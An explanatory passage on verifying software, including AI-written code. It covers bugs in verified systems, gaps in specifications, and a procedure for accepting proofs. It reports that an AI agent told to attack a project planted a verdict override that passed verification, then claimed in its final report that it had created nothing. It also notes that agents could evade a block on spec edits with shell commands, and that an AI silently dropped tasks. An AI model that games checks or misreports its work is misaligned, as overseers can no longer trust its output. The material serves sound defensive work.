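Two of Verdi's bugs concerned snapshots, the copies of its state that a server saves to disk. The unverified code erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. It also treated any failure to open the snapshot as a sign that none existed, so after a temporary error, such as too many open files, a restarted server could answer as if none of the earlier operations had taken place.

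The study also gives strong evidence in favour of proof. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols, although such errors are common in unverified systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. The faulty interface components were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted base.

The same weakness turned up in Philipp's 2026 project, in a program that checks solver proofs. Verus had verified the checking, but not the step that prints the verdict. A version with two calls swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then added a precondition to the function that reports success, so a call to it verifies only if the verdict is proved right first.

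The body of that function still contained trusted code. An AI agent told to attack the project changed that code so that a setting outside the program could replace the printed verdict. The altered checker passed both Verus and the test suites. The agent wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp's tools now store a hash of every file of trusted input and output code and stop if any file changes. These faults were planted, so they show where a proof gives no protection but don't measure how often released software fails there.

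### The specification and the intention

A proof cannot reveal what the specification leaves out, such as the key formula in Philipp's SSH code. IronFleet's specification similarly left out the requirement that the server carry out each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and if the request is to add 1 to a counter, repeating it makes the count wrong. IronFleet contained code to prevent this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the system still passed verification.

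IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had proved linearizability, which roughly means that the servers together behave like a single one, and in their understanding this doesn't require each request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues thought most applications would expect that guarantee. A buyer who had read only the word "linearizable" could easily have expected more than the proof established.

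Published specifications contain plain errors too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI agents auditing CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code in Lean, flagged 80 of its reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. Standards can also be wrong. The SMT-LIB standard, which defines the input language of SMT solvers, describes how to convert bits to a floating-point number, and Philipp found that a literal reading of this description disagrees with Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

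A specification may also be correct but leave room for sabotage. The specification for Philipp's proof checker requires that the formula be unsatisfiable whenever the program accepts a proof. Philipp didn't build such a program, but one could meet this requirement while secretly copying its input to someone else or rejecting valid proofs whenever a hidden trigger appeared.

### A procedure for accepting verified code

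A buyer can control many of these risks without reading the implementation.

The first step is to fix the specification before the work starts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) recommends registering the requirements and acceptance criteria in advance, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards. The buyer should keep the original where the agent cannot reach it, so that specification comparison detects any change. Philipp's project kept its frozen specifications on the agents' machine and blocked the editing tools from changing them, but agents could still do so with ordinary shell commands.

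Next, the buyer rebuilds everything on a clean machine, using a fixed version of the verifier and the buyer's own options. The script that runs the verifier also matters. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading Dafny's output at the line that counts errors, so it missed a later message that Z3 had crashed and built the program even if the program asserted `false`.

Pinning the version is necessary because solver-based proofs are fragile. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that verified Dafny code stops verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. But a pinned version also keeps its bugs, including the three in Verus. The buyer should look up the known soundness bugs and repeat the verification when a corrected version appears. If verification then fails, the proof may only need repair.

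The third step is to list every remaining assumption in what Philipp's project calls a trust manifest. The manifest includes a justification for each escape hatch, each trusted parser and output routine, and each tool whose results nobody checks. A program compares the manifest with the code and reports any difference. The program's first version failed to detect an `assume(false)` in an included file with an unusual extension and an `external_body` attribute split across two lines. Each entry should have an owner who rechecks the assumption when a library or device changes.

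Antoneac and colleagues summarize such a list on a scale of "none", "narrow", "moderate" and "full". "Narrow" means that only a small helper is unproved, and "full" means that most or all operations that change the data are trusted. A buyer can use the scale to tell whether a long list concerns a few peripheral functions or most of the product.

Contracts on external code need run-time tests. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs the connecting code with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and failing system calls. These tests, together with the toolkit's checks of specifications and tools, automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Buyers who also test the finished program may notice compiler errors.

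Finally, people review the specification and the list. They should run the vacuity and mutation tests first, so they don't spend time on a contract that permits anything. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues add in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that reviewers must look for postconditions that are too weak and for differences between the formal model and the real programming language. The IronFleet case suggests asking someone who will use the system to describe what it must never do, then checking the specification for each item.

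| Step | What a program can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the specification | Compare the submission with the original | Expert time before the work begins |
| Rebuild and verify | Everything | Machine time, which solver certificates roughly doubled in Philipp's project |
| List the assumptions | Find the entries and detect changes | Writing reasons and rechecking them |
| Test external contracts | Run the tests and generate faults | Building a test setup for each interface |
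| Review the specification and the list | Look for vacuous or weak contracts | Expert time, which grows with their length |

### How much reading a proof saves

Many researchers value proof mainly because it means nobody has to read the code. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite. A specification's literal meaning is fixed, even if reviewers disagree about whether it captures the intention, whereas a test suite only gives examples of what its designer had in mind. People can write and review a specification once, then check any number of implementations against it. *AI with Authority* goes further and describes reviewing the proved statement as the only duty left to people.

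According to Donaldson, the operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof that the code matches its specification. A reviewer who trusts the proof assistant doesn't need to read either the code or the proof. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software written with AI, nobody inspected the code line by line. When the program grew to include scheduled operations, one rule about the conservation of money did not change, and neither did its proof.

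In the same case study, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections once the specifications were longer than a few pages. The study's evidence that the code was correct came partly from inspecting simulation output, so it doesn't show that reading the specification was enough.

The specifications that Amrollahi and colleagues wrote for six known bugs in widely used Python projects are short, with a median of 28 lines, but each covers only the property that the bug violated. One concerns a function that should accept only rearrangements of a list in which no element keeps its place. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a function that rejects everything would satisfy this specification. A full specification of the function would be longer, and one for the whole project much longer.

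Complete specifications of large systems can approach the size of the code. By Donaldson's figures, an early version of the CompCert compiler had about 6,000 lines, and the definitions of the languages it handles had about 4,000. A reviewer can skip the definitions of the intermediate languages, but must still judge whether the rest describe C and the machine's instructions correctly. The reviewer therefore reads at least a third less than by reading the compiler itself, but the reduction is smaller than for a sorting function, where a page of specification can replace thousands of lines of code. In Swamy's F* project, specifications made up only about a twentieth of the total, but that still left 5,000 lines of logic to review.

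Length is not the only thing that makes a formal definition hard to check. Philipp's agents wrote one for one of Verus's intermediate languages. It failed four of six independent reviews, although the project's own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer found that two trusted programs could read the same specially written symbol differently, which allowed a false query to pass every check. A person who read only the definition could easily have missed this, because the fault lay in how the two programs interpreted the symbol.

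The amount of reading that a proof saves therefore depends mainly on whether the program's purpose has a short, exact description. Donaldson's current project aims to verify the software that runs large language models. The code is complicated because it has to be fast, but its output should equal a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. Donaldson calls such a clean specification unusual for a large system. Banking software, by contrast, has to follow many separate rules, and the proof doesn't cover any rule left out of the specification.

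AI agents can help review long specifications, and in Philipp's project their counterexamples exposed real faults. But nearly all the agents that wrote and reviewed the specifications used the same model. Philipp warns that their errors are therefore not independent, and suggests using a second family of models for part of the work.
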